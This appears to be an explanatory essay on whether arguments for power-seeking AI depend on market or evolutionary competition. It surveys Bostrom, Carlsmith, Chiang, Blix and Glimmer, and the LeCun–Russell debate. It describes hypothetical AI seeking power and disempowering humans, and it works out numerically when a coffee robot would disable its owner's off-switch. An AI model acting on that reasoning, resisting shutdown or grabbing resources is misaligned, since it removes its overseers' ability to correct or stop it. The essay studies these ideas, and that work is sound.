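# Do arguments for power-seeking AI rest on market and competition metaphors?

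## What the argument says, and how it could depend on competition

In artificial intelligence (AI) safety research, the argument from power-seeking is that power would be useful to a capable AI system with almost any goal, so the system would tend to seek it and might eventually take control of the future away from people. Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. A system seeks power when it chooses actions that give it more of this ability than the alternatives would.

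Some critics think that the researchers who make this argument are projecting, which means attributing to AI the motives or behaviour of the people or institutions describing it. Companies under market pressure try to grow without limit, and animals that evolved among rivals fight over territory. These critics say the researchers have assumed that AI will behave like one or the other. Defenders answer that the reasoning does not depend on companies or animals. A third camp holds that competition is a real cause of power-seeking, not a metaphor. Who is right depends on whether and where competition enters the argument.

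### The argument in ordinary words

Carlsmith (2021) gives a full version of the argument in plain language in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or political strategy. These systems make plans using a model of the world that is accurate enough to predict what gaining power would bring about. If such a system has an objective that its designers did not intend, Carlsmith expects it to have an incentive to gain power, because power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". Power gives a system more options, and a system that prefers some outcomes to others is more likely to have a good one within reach if it has more options. Carlsmith suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading name for the phenomenon.

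Not every fault in an AI system's objectives makes it seek power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, in certain storms, sends electricity only to the first. That could do serious harm, but it isn't an attempt to gain power. The system would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to calculate better routes for the current, or resisted the engineers who came to take it off the grid.

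Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, had already named the underlying idea instrumental convergence and given it its standard wording. He wrote that attaining certain intermediate aims "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. For example, an agent that still exists next year can go on working towards its goal, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival as such. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow puts the idea more briefly, saying that a wide range of ends have common means.

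Bostrom built on papers from 2008 in which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described "basic drives" of advanced AI. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a human psychological urge. He pointed out that most people file their tax returns, though nobody has a drive to do it. He also opens his paper by warning against reading human motives into machines. An AI might have no aim except to count the grains of sand on one beach, and might not care about reputation or rivalry. So the argument, at least as he meant it, starts by setting human motives aside.

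### Three claims of rising strength

Bostrom's thesis moves from what would help an agent to what agents will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two and adds a stronger claim, which the argument needs if it is to end in catastrophe:

- Usefulness: certain aims, such as gaining power, would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals.
- Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those aims.
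- Disempowerment: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control.

An agent may not pursue something even if it would be useful. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if escape were certain, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals will not always sacrifice the rest for one. Whether an agent pursues something also depends on the effort required. Carlsmith observes that very few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

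Getting from pursuit to disempowerment takes more argument. Nearly everyone pursues some money, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because most people would not enjoy it. Thorstad thinks the leading arguments fail to establish the disempowerment claim. One of the three claims might depend on competition even if another does not.

### One rover, five terms

Technical versions of the argument use a few terms from decision theory and machine learning, which one small example can illustrate. A rover lands on an empty planet. It can either switch itself off permanently or try to drive to a ridge. The drive fails one time in ten, which also leaves the rover permanently off. If it reaches the ridge, it can go on to a crater or an ice field, and it stays at whichever it chooses.

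A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how strongly an agent prefers it. The rover's utilities might be 1 for the ice field, 0.4 for the crater and 0 for being off. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Setting out for the ice then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Setting out for the crater has 0.36 and switching off has 0, so an agent that maximises expected utility heads for the ice.

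A Markov decision process (MDP) models the same situation using states, actions and the probabilities of moving between states. The rover's MDP has five states: landing site, ridge, crater, ice field and off. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number that the agent receives in each state. The rover might receive 1 for each time step on the ice, 0.4 for each step in the crater and 0 elsewhere. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, such as "from the landing site drive to the ridge, and from the ridge drive to the ice".

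Because rewards in an MDP add up over time, modellers usually discount later ones. If each step counts nine-tenths as much as the step before, the ice policy has an expected total of 7.29, against about 2.92 for the crater policy and 0 for switching off. The ice policy is therefore optimal, meaning it has the highest expected total. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) use this framework in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They measure an agent's power in a given state by how well it could do from there on average, over many possible reward functions. They call their exact formula POWER.

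If we ignore the rover's purpose, there are six ways to assign the utilities 1, 0.4 and 0 to ice, crater and off. In two of them, off has the highest utility, and the rover switches itself off. In the other four, it drives to the ridge. More assignments favor the ridge because it leaves two outcomes open, while switching off leaves one. This is a small example of instrumental convergence, and it involves no competition, because the rover is alone on the planet.

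It is only a tendency. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reserves the term "absolute" convergence for aims that an agent with randomly generated goals would choose with certainty, and reaching the ridge is not such an aim. The figure of four in six also depends on treating every assignment of utilities as equally likely, which is a large assumption about a machine that people built for a purpose.

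### Three ways to depend on a market

Someone who calls the argument a market metaphor could mean that its authors got the idea by watching firms compete, that they use economists' words such as "resources", "costs" and "acquisition", or that the argument depends on the premise that the AI has a competitor.

Competition affects an argument's validity, meaning whether the conclusion follows from the premises, only if the argument uses it as a premise. Borrowed words are the least serious form of dependence. Turner and colleagues illustrate power with the phrase "money is power" and mention a parallel in economics, where turnpike theory deals with paths of accumulation that tend to be optimal. But their definition of POWER doesn't mention money or markets, and replacing the word "power" with "average achievable reward" would leave the mathematics unchanged.

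A belief's origins deserve more attention than its vocabulary. Scientists often borrow from other fields. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which founded game theory, openly recommends trying in economics the principles that had led to progress in physics. That borrowing doesn't refute the book's theorems, because they have proofs. But some beliefs have little support except that they seem obvious to the people who hold them. If those people would find a belief obvious because of where they work, whether or not it was true, its obviousness is poor evidence.

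This worry applies more to some of the three claims than to others. Anyone can check the reasoning behind the usefulness claim, as with the rover. The disempowerment claim depends much more on judgement about which goals future systems will have and how much they would sacrifice for them, and the habits of a competitive industry could well bias that judgement.

Competition can also be a premise at one step of a longer case and absent from the others. *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* (Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini 2024) divides the case into four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that might end in catastrophe, and why anyone would deploy such systems. The answer to the first question is instrumental convergence, which does not refer to competitors. A struggle between AI and humans over resources is part of the answer to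 the third, as a consequence of power-seeking. Competition between companies and between governments is part of the answer to the fourth, as a reason for developers to hurry and neglect safety. Showing that the AI race is a passing feature of capitalism would therefore weaken the case for catastrophe, but not the reason for expecting power-seeking.

### Economics with and without other people

"Utility" is an economist's word, but it need not imply a market, because economics contains a theory of one agent's choices as well as a theory of competing agents. Von Neumann and Morgenstern carefully distinguished the two. Their model of the lone chooser is Robinson Crusoe, who has certain wants and certain goods and controls every variable that affects the result except for things like the weather. He can deal with the weather by working out probabilities and taking an average, so he faces what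 they call "an ordinary maximum problem".

When a person trades with others, the result also depends on what the others do. The others have their own purposes, and their choices depend on what they expect this person to choose. Von Neumann and Morgenstern insist that nobody can treat such people as a natural condition like the weather, and they developed game theory to handle these cases.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates the same divide with a traveller choosing among three bridges. The first is safe, falling rocks make the second deadly one time in ten, and cobras make the third deadly one time in five. The traveller only needs to compare the odds. But if the traveller is a fugitive, and an armed pursuer on the far bank is choosing which bridge to guard, comparing the odds is no longer enough, because the pursuer can also work out any good reason for picking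 a particular bridge.

Like Robinson Crusoe, the rover is alone, so it has no market to compete in even if it has a utility function. A second rover whose goal was to have the ice field to itself would change the problem, because the first rover's chance of getting there would then depend on what each expected the other to do.

A model with only one agent can still reflect competition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that each firm in a perfectly competitive market can treat all the others as passive features of its environment. Economists can therefore model such a firm as if it were alone, with its rivals represented only by a price. Similarly, in a model of AI, the rover's one-in-ten chance of breaking down might represent sand in the gears or the average success rate of a saboteur. To show that competition plays no part in a model, one therefore has to ask where its numbers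 come from.

### Taking the rivals away

A rival is an agent whose gains are at least partly another agent's losses. We can test whether competition is a premise by removing every rival from the story and seeing which conclusions still follow. The test keeps physical obstacles such as storms, distance and worn bearings, because they can frustrate a goal without anyone gaining. It also keeps cooperation. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems, and which could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computing. Money would be worthless to this AI without other people, but it needs them as helpers rather than rivals.

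People who want to switch a machine off count as rivals, since they succeed exactly when the machine fails. Without them, the machine would have reason to protect itself only against accidents and decay. The disempowerment claim can't be tested by removing humans altogether, since there would be nobody to disempower, so they have to stay as bystanders who neither resist nor compete. If the machine's plans would still strip them of control, conflict is a result of those plans. Competition is a premise if the plans would do so only because the humans might fight back or another machine might take control first.

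Bostrom ran a version of this test in 2012. He considered a "singleton", here a superintelligent agent with no significant rivals or opposition. He noted that people accumulate wealth largely for status, mates and influence, but called it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that an AI outside any "competitive social world" would therefore stop at the modest amount of computing it needs to run. More matter and energy would let the singleton think faster, last longer and keep backups. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check its count again and again, provided it had no better use for them. With self-copying space probes, collecting more resources would take so little effort that a tiny benefit could justify it.

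Most of this argument holds even if the AI has no rivals. The exception is the "perimeter defenses" that Bostrom also lists, which would then only protect against things like meteorites. The rest assumes that expansion takes almost no resources and that more resources would always serve the AI's goal at least slightly. Both assumptions are open to dispute, but neither involves a competitor.

Competition can even weaken the case for expansion. Bostrom points out that a latecomer may have nothing left to colonise if other agents have already claimed everything within reach. Competition can also give an agent new motives. Carlsmith notes that an agent with opponents has reason to control things it has no direct use for, simply to keep the opponents from having them.

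## The view that fears of power-seeking AI describe capitalism

In the best-known story about a power-seeking machine, someone gives a superintelligent AI the single aim of making paperclips. The AI pursues this aim without limit until it has turned the whole Earth into paperclips, leaving no place for people. It has no competitors and no malice toward anyone. AI safety researchers tell the story to show how a harmless-sounding goal could end in catastrophe, but some critics think it is really about companies.

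### The startup in the strawberry field

In 2017 the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave Vanity Fair the example of an AI built to pick strawberries. It keeps redesigning itself to pick more, until it destroys civilisation and covers the planet with strawberry fields. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang asked why technologists take this scenario seriously when most people find it absurd. He suggested that perhaps they already know entities that behave this way, namely Silicon Valley companies.

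Chiang thinks the strawberry AI "does what every tech startup wishes it could do" by growing exponentially and destroying its competitors until it has a monopoly. It ignores the damage it causes, like a company that tells its staff to "move fast and break things", as Facebook once did. Nobody can switch it off, which reminds Chiang of entrepreneurs who ask who will stop them instead of asking permission.

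The AI also lacks what psychologists call insight, the ability to recognise one's own condition. It can solve problems that no human could, yet it never considers whether its plan is a good idea, something almost every adult has done at some point. Chiang found this odd until he realised that corporations lack insight too. The people who run them may have it, but the market doesn't reward them for using it.

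Chiang concludes that Silicon Valley has "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He thinks the fears are sincere but mistaken, so he is accusing Silicon Valley of projection, not lying. If tech companies were spreading fear to distract the public from their own conduct, he reasons, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg would be issuing the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg is "pretty complacent" about AI. That complacency also fits poorly with Chiang's own explanation. If running a ruthless company led people to imagine ruthless machines, the head of Facebook should have been among the first to fear them.

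In the same month the novelist Charles Stross (2017) told the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig, that artificial intelligence has existed for centuries as "very old, very slow AIs we call corporations". He argues that a corporation is artificial, has goals, and can replace any of its human parts, including the chief executive. He also applies the term instrumental convergence to corporations. Whether they make electric cars, brew beer or sell life insurance, they all need revenue, and one that makes no money goes bust or falls to "a bigger predator". He calls Musk's alarm "mirror-blind", since Musk runs several such machines. The novelist Cory Doctorow described the talk for Boing Boing (2017) and wrote that captains of industry were "projecting their fears of the businesses they nominally command" onto computers.

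Stross's example partly supports the people he is criticising. If companies with very different purposes all end up seeking revenue, then different ends do have common means in at least one kind of goal-directed system. But the example doesn't explain why. Even the only brewery in the world would need revenue to pay for malt and wages. A brewery with competitors also needs revenue because a more profitable one might take it over. An AI without rivals would still need resources to pursue its goals, but it wouldn't need them to prevent a takeover.

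### From the oil well to the paperclip

Blix and Glimmer (2025) present the fullest version of the view in *Why We Fear AI*. Hagen Blix is a cognitive scientist, and Ingeborg Glimmer does machine-learning research in industry. A reader can accept the early steps of their argument without accepting the later ones.

They start with the pressure on people who manage capital, meaning assets that yield more assets. Such people are "bound to seek profit, or else to be cast aside and replaced". In Convergence Magazine's interview *Why We Fear AI w/ Hagen Blix*, Blix imagines a chief executive of ExxonMobil who reads about climate change and decides to leave the oil in the ground. Expected profits fall, the share price drops, and the shareholders vote in someone who will drill. The pressure to drill would remain even if every executive and shareholder changed.

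Blix and Glimmer infer that machines can acquire something like a will. For example, an oil well can extract oil as a piece of technology, but must do so when it functions as capital. This will belongs to the board in the sense that the board gives the orders, but in another sense it belongs to nobody, because no board member is free to decide otherwise. The cultural critic Mark Fisher argued that people find this almost impossible to grasp and keep assuming that someone is in charge.

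People automatically imagine a mind behind words, even when they know that the words come from a chatbot and no person wrote them. Blix and Glimmer take this point from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known paper by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues. Blix and Glimmer suspect that people imagine the same person behind the chatbot's text and behind the will of capitalism, which belongs to no one.

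The rest of the argument depends on an inference about how people imagine AI. People guess about the future from past experience, and capital is "the only form in which technology is autonomous today". So when they imagine an autonomous AI, they give it capital's will to profit.

Blix and Glimmer's main example is the paperclip story. They read it as the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted brooms fetch water until they cause a flood, moved into a factory. They think the factory setting should have made it plain that the story was about production for limitless profit. Instead, its tellers blame "superintelligence", as if it were a coincidence that the tool's goal matches every corporate board's. In Blix and Glimmer's view, this mistakes a problem with how people use tools under capitalism for a problem with the tool.

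Blix and Glimmer call their idea a "suspicion" and say they are writing about why people react to AI as they do, rather than about AI as such. Their publisher makes a stronger claim, advertising the book as asserting that the fears "are actually about capitalism".

The claim that fears of power-seeking AI describe capitalism is open to doubt, because people had other models for a tool that won't stop. The Liberati's *Tech and the future part two* (2026), a blog post that quotes Chiang with approval, traces the story of the sorcerer's apprentice to Lucian of Samosata in the second century. People could evidently fear a servant that carries out an order without limit long before capitalism. Capitalism may explain why modern storytellers put the servant in a factory, but it can't be the only source of the fear.

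Nicolas Villarreal's *Pre-Digestion of the Status Quo* (2025), a review of the book from the left, also disputes its starting point. He argues that capitalists can resist the pressure to invest when they don't compete too much with one another, and that they have done so in recent decades. If he is right, that pressure comes from competition between capitalists and weakens when they compete less. The paperclip AI, by contrast, expands only because its goal is more paperclips.

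### Distraction, sales pitch or disease

Other critics also connect the fear of AI with capitalism, many of them without accusing anyone of projection. In *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, Evgeny Morozov (2023) mainly attacks an optimistic belief, "A.G.I.-ism", which holds that artificial general intelligence (a system generally smarter than humans) is inevitable and will benefit everyone once it is safe. He considers this belief an offshoot of neoliberalism that shares its preference for private companies over public institutions and for efficiency over social concerns. On the danger itself, he writes that such a system "may or may not prove an existential threat".

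El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that fear of power-seeking AI works mainly as an "ideological distraction" from surveillance capitalism and from the concentration of computing power in a few hands. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, traces the story of a coming superintelligence to "particular corridors of power" and finds little scientific consensus behind it. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) adds that talk of catastrophe hides present conflicts over energy, water, labour and data, and may help large laboratories win licensing rules that keep smaller competitors out.

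In September 2026 two critics went further and questioned the companies' sincerity. Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argued that stories of rogue AI impress investors. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, argued that the companies fear their competitors, and that a frightening story could win them protection from one another and from China. This differs from Doctorow's 2017 accusation of projection, because an executive who exaggerates a danger to raise money is not projecting. Critics who make both accusations therefore need to apply them to different people.

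None of these charges bears directly on what a capable AI would do. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs the distraction argument premise by premise and questions whether talk of existential risk causes the effects critics attribute to it. For example, technology executives dominate public debate about AI, but their prominence probably comes from the power and money they already had. Even if the distraction argument succeeded, it would show only that talk of existential risk draws attention away from other dangers, which could be true even if the risk is real.

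In *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (Jacobin, November 2026), the media scholar Nick Couldry departs from this view, writing that the latest fears "were not hype". He cites OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who reported that the company was losing its ability to check on its models by reading their written reasoning. By 2026, people could test AI models directly and no longer had to guess about autonomous AI from their experience of capital. Couldry still calls capitalism "the disease", because he thinks companies are building dangerous systems for profit. He therefore treats the danger as real, whereas Chiang considers it largely imaginary.

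### How a strawberry company would behave

Chiang's comparison is looser than it first appears. He says the strawberry AI destroys its competitors, but his retelling of the story includes no competitors, customers or prices. The AI's goal is strawberries, whereas a real strawberry company grows them to make money. Such a company would not cover the planet in fruit, since strawberries would become worthless long before then and nobody would be left to buy them. A monopolist would have even more reason to hold back, because it could keep the price up by growing less. Chiang could answer that he had startups in mind, which often chase growth at a loss, but their investors accept the losses because they expect profits later.

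What would a superintelligence do if it did follow market logic? The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, assumes a superintelligence that is acquisitive and does not share human goals, and asks when it would stop short of taking everything. He considers three situations:

- Several superintelligences exist and people can flee from one to another. Competition for people then restrains each of them.
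- Only one exists and people can't escape. It still gains from what they produce, so it behaves like a rational autocrat and keeps them productive.
- The superintelligence has no long-term stake in humanity. People can still withhold what they would have produced later, which gives it a reason to trade instead of stealing.

People fare worse in each situation than in the one before, but catastrophe isn't inevitable in any of them. These results all depend on people producing something that the AI wants and could not get more cheaply without them, which may not hold for a superintelligence. Still, they count against the idea that the paperclip story is just economics applied to machines. Economics, at least as Thompson applies it, leads to a milder forecast, in which competition between AIs protects people best.

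### Alexander's reply

In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander agreed with Chiang that the AIs in these stories resemble companies, but denied that the resemblance is a reason to dismiss the stories. He noted that people call the Pentagon's budget a black hole, yet nobody used the budget as evidence against black holes when astronomers were still unsure whether they existed.

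Alexander also thinks the resemblance may arise simply because all of these systems optimise for something. Evolution optimises for reproduction, companies optimise for money, and a superintelligent AI would optimise for whatever goal it had. Such a system can have information about human values without acting on it. Facebook's staff know that people enjoy offline friendships, for example, but the company has no incentive to do anything about it. The resemblance doesn't show that AI is harmless, just as the fact that fusion power plants would work like stars doesn't show that nobody will ever build one.

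Physicists know that stars run on fusion, but that comparison assumes a superintelligent AI would pursue one goal relentlessly, which Chiang doubts. The mechanisms also differ, since companies pursue profit relentlessly partly because markets weed out those that don't, and the lone AI in the story has been through no such process. Alexander shows that the resemblance could have a cause other than projection, but not that it does.

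He is more persuasive when he argues that projection is easy to diagnose. As a psychiatrist, he is reluctant to diagnose it even in patients, because he has seen amateurs explain away a woman's fear that her husband hated their children when the husband was in fact abusing the children. He adds that anyone with a little ingenuity can explain away a scientific theory in the same way. In his parody, Einstein was a superstar whose fame helped physics suck up resources from the humanities, so he imagined stars that suck up everything around them. Because people can invent such stories about true theories as easily as false ones, a plausible story about projection doesn't show whether a theory is true.

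Finally, Alexander says Chiang has the history wrong. He says the theory came from Bostrom, an Oxford professor, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before Silicon Valley's tycoons did. Some critics of the theory also say it didn't start with the tycoons. El Louadi traces the reasoning to a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, and Villarreal says the movement began with isolated teenagers on internet forums.

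In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) returns to the question of who fears AI. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. He also notes that Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry.

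This history weakens Chiang's version, in which people in Silicon Valley imagined a dangerous AI that resembled Silicon Valley. It weakens Blix and Glimmer's wider version much less, because Oxford professors and teenagers on forums live under capitalism too. But if living under capitalism produces the fear, nearly everyone should have it, and capitalism can't by itself explain why Amodei is afraid and Zuckerberg was not.

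### Whether Chiang was writing about AI at all

Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point. One commenter, komponisto, wrote that Chiang's argument "is really about capitalism, not AI". On this reading, Chiang says that capitalism is dangerous in the ways that billionaires think AI is dangerous. This is no reason to think AI is safe, and a person could consistently worry about both.

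The reading fits the end of the essay, where Chiang asks companies to behave better than the AIs they fear. It fits Blix and Glimmer better, since they say outright that AI is not their subject. But Chiang also makes claims about AI. He writes that the fears are probably genuine but "that doesn't mean they reflect a real threat". He also says the idea of superintelligence is so vague that it could take "almost any form with equal justification", such as a benevolent genie, or a mathematician who spends all its time on theorems humans can't understand.

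This last claim is the closest he comes to arguing against power-seeking, but it fails. Instrumental convergence is the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, so saying that the goals could be anything doesn't refute it. Another of Alexander's readers pointed out that a mathematician who cared only about theorems, and had enough power, would turn people's atoms into extra brain to prove better ones. The genie would also find power useful, though it might use it kindly.

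Chiang's examples are more effective against the stronger claims that AI systems would pursue power and would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. His mathematician might be content with the computer it has if gaining more power took too much effort or if it also cared about other things. Neither Chiang nor Alexander offers evidence on these claims in their exchange.

Chiang thinks a superintelligent AI ought to have the insight to realise that covering the planet in strawberry fields isn't in its own interest or anyone else's. But an AI that wanted only strawberries could review its plan carefully and still approve of it. Reflection restrains people because they have other values to weigh against the plan. Companies employ people who have such values, and Stross concedes that real companies, unlike the paperclip maximiser, have several agendas. An AI with a single goal would therefore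 have even less to restrain it than a company has. The comparison with companies can't settle whether anyone will build such an AI.

### What would turn the diagnosis into a refutation

If the critics are right that people find the paperclip story natural because they live among profit-seeking companies, that would explain much of the story's appeal. It would also weaken the storytellers' intuitions as evidence, along with surveys that count how many experts share them, but it would not weaken an argument that had other support. Alexander illustrates this with Hollywood celebrities who campaign against global warming, some of whom have behaved very badly. Nobody treats their behaviour as evidence about carbon dioxide, because the case for global warming doesn't rest on what celebrities say.

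The charge has force against anyone who uses companies as evidence about AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might gradually lose control to AI, cites a description of corporations as "machines that enforce a singleness of purpose". That is fair in a paper that treats competition as a real cause of the danger. But someone who argues that a lone AI would seek power because companies do is assuming competition, and needs to show that companies would behave the same way without it. Evidence from monopolies, charities and state bodies could test this. If those with a clear purpose and no competitors usually stopped expanding once they had what they needed, companies would be a poor guide to an AI without rivals.

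To refute the argument, critics would have to show either that one of its steps fails when there is no rival or that AI systems don't behave as it predicts. They could test the prediction by giving capable systems a wide range of goals in settings where extra power would help and nobody is competing for it. If the systems took only what their tasks required, and sought more only when given a rival to beat or a profit target to meet, the researchers would have mistaken a description of market competitors for a description of intelligent agents in general.

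## The view that they describe evolved rivalry, and the coffee-robot reply

Other critics trace the picture of power-seeking AI to rivalry among animals instead of competition among companies. In many species, individuals that won fights over food, mates and rank tended to leave more offspring. These critics think people who expect a clever machine to seek power mistake a drive that evolved through such fights for a part of intelligence.

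### Horns, elephants and orangutans

Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made this case in 2019 in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so the goal itself has to come from something else. In living things, it came from natural selection, which built in instincts to survive and reproduce. LeCun and Zador argue that intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do", and that we easily link the two because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they see no reason for these systems to have a survival instinct, let alone an urge to rule.

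LeCun and Zador draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance, though males sometimes fight over them. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

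The elephants are the best part of this evidence. Males and females of one species presumably differ little in intelligence but greatly in how much they fight, so intelligence alone can't be what makes the males fight. But the males fight because winning gets them something. LeCun came close to saying this himself in a 2024 interview with the journalist Billy Perrigo, when he explained that orangutans have no drive to dominate "because it's completely useless to them". If animals lack the drive where dominance is useless, the next question is whether power would be useless to an AI, and according to the argument from power-seeking, it would not be.

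Dominance is also narrower than power. An orangutan may not care about its rank among other orangutans, but it still looks for food and protects its life, and survival and resources are two of the aims on Bostrom's list. When LeCun brought up orangutans' lack of interest in dominance, Perrigo replied that this was why humans are the dominant species and orangutans are not. Perrigo conceded too much by accepting that an urge to dominate explains the outcome, since people can clear a forest to grow palm oil without wanting to dominate the apes that live there.

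### Pinker's two fears

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker says that stories of AI tyranny "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Human intelligence is a product of natural selection, "an inherently competitive process", so in human brains reasoning comes bundled with goals such as "dominating rivals and amassing resources". Pinker distinguishes being smart from wanting something, and thinks the storytellers have confused one primate's brain circuits with intelligence in general.

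Bostrom would agree with that last point, since his sand-counting AI is very smart and wants almost nothing that a person wants. He and Pinker disagree about the two goals in Pinker's bundle. Bostrom's five convergent aims include amassing resources but not dominating rivals, and his reason for including resources has nothing to do with primates. Pinker may well be right about where the human appetite for resources came from, but a machine could have a different reason for gathering them.

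Pinker also discusses a second fear, that a machine will harm people by accident while pursuing a goal they gave it. An AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town, for example. He calls such scenarios self-refuting because they require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. They also require an AI that can rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what people meant. In his view, the ability to choose an action that best satisfies conflicting goals is part of intelligence, so engineers could not forget to install it. His answer to this fear does not rely on evolution.

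The point about engineers is serious, and LeCun relies on it too. The point about misunderstanding is weaker, because a system can balance only the goals it has. The AI at the dam could fully understand that people don't want to drown and still open the gates if its objective gave their lives no weight.

### Russell's robot

LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and several well-known AI researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) reproduces the exchange. Elliot Olds opened it by pointing out that the people most worried about AI don't base their worry on AI having an instinct. They think an AI told to make money on the stock market would resist shutdown because shutdown would stop it from making money.

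The computer scientist Stuart Russell then described a Markov decision process in which an agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human in the process has "some probability, however small" of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the agent will necessarily press the button as part of the optimal way to fetch the coffee, without any hatred, desire for power or survival instinct. He added that nobody could address the point because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

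Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 5% chance that the owner switches the robot off before it reaches the coffee. Going straight for the coffee then has an expected value of 0.95. The robot could instead spend one step disabling the switch, after which nothing can stop it. If each step of delay reduces the value of the coffee by 1%, this plan is worth 0.99, so the optimal policy is to disable the switch.

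Now suppose the chance is only half of one percent. Going straight for the coffee is worth 0.995, which is better than 0.99, so the robot leaves the switch alone. In general, with a discount of γ per step and a probability p that the owner switches the robot off, disabling wins when

γ > 1 − p.

With a discount of 0.99, p has to be above 1%. Russell's "however small" is true only if disabling the switch takes no time or effort. Otherwise, some risks are too small to be worth removing. Russell also told Vanity Fair that "any goal whatsoever" gives a machine a reason to preserve its own existence. That is too strong as well, because the rover could best serve some of its possible goals by switching itself off.

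Even with these corrections, self-protection doesn't require an instinct. The robot's reward depends only on coffee, yet for many values of γ and p the best plan includes disabling its owner's switch. The calculation would be the same if the button killed the owner instead of disabling the switch, because the objective doesn't distinguish between the two.

### A battery in place of the owner

The owner in this story counts as a rival. We can test whether that matters by supposing the robot works alone in an empty building. There is a 5% chance that its battery dies on the way to the coffee machine, and fitting a spare takes one step. Going straight there is worth 0.95 and fitting the spare first is worth 0.99, so the robot fits the spare.

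The numbers are the same as before because the owner appeared in the calculation only as a probability, much as bad weather did for Robinson Crusoe. What the owner wanted was not part of it. Self-protection therefore follows from having a goal that something might interrupt, whether that is a person, a worn part or a flight of stairs. To that extent, Russell's argument still holds when every rival is removed.

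The two stories differ in who gets hurt. A robot that carries a spare battery harms nobody, and its owner would probably want it to carry one. The robot comes into conflict with people only when a person is the thing most likely to stop it from finishing its task, and that can happen even if the robot has no competitive drive.

### LeCun's five replies

Bengio, a founder of modern deep learning along with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, asked LeCun to respond to Russell. LeCun offered five points:

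1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to preserve itself, so people can turn it off.
2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms.
3. Competent designers would also include a way to add new terms later, as education and laws do for people.
4. Even the most intelligent machine is open to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person who is far more intelligent than it is.
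5. A second machine built only to neutralise the first would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

The first reply is right about a robot that has to fetch only one cup. But suppose the robot must fetch a cup every morning, each morning counts 99% as much as the one before, and each morning there is a 5% chance that the owner switches the robot off for good before it delivers. Leaving the switch alone is then worth about 16 cups. Spending the first morning disabling the switch, and so delivering no cup that day, is worth 99, provided that nothing else ever stops the robot. Disabling the switch would be worthwhile even if the daily risk were only about one in ten thousand. Russell's "however small" is therefore mostly right for robots with standing orders, and owners would presumably want to give many machines such orders.

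LeCun put most weight on the safeguards. He compared Russell's worry to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" The model can test this too. Suppose the designers subtract a penalty from the robot's total if it disables the switch. In the one-cup case disabling is worth 0.99 minus the penalty, and leaving the switch alone is worth 0.95, so any penalty above 0.04 is enough. The general condition is

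penalty > γ − (1 − p).

A penalty of 0.1 would be more than enough to remove the behaviour Russell described, so LeCun is right that one extra term is sufficient in a model this simple.

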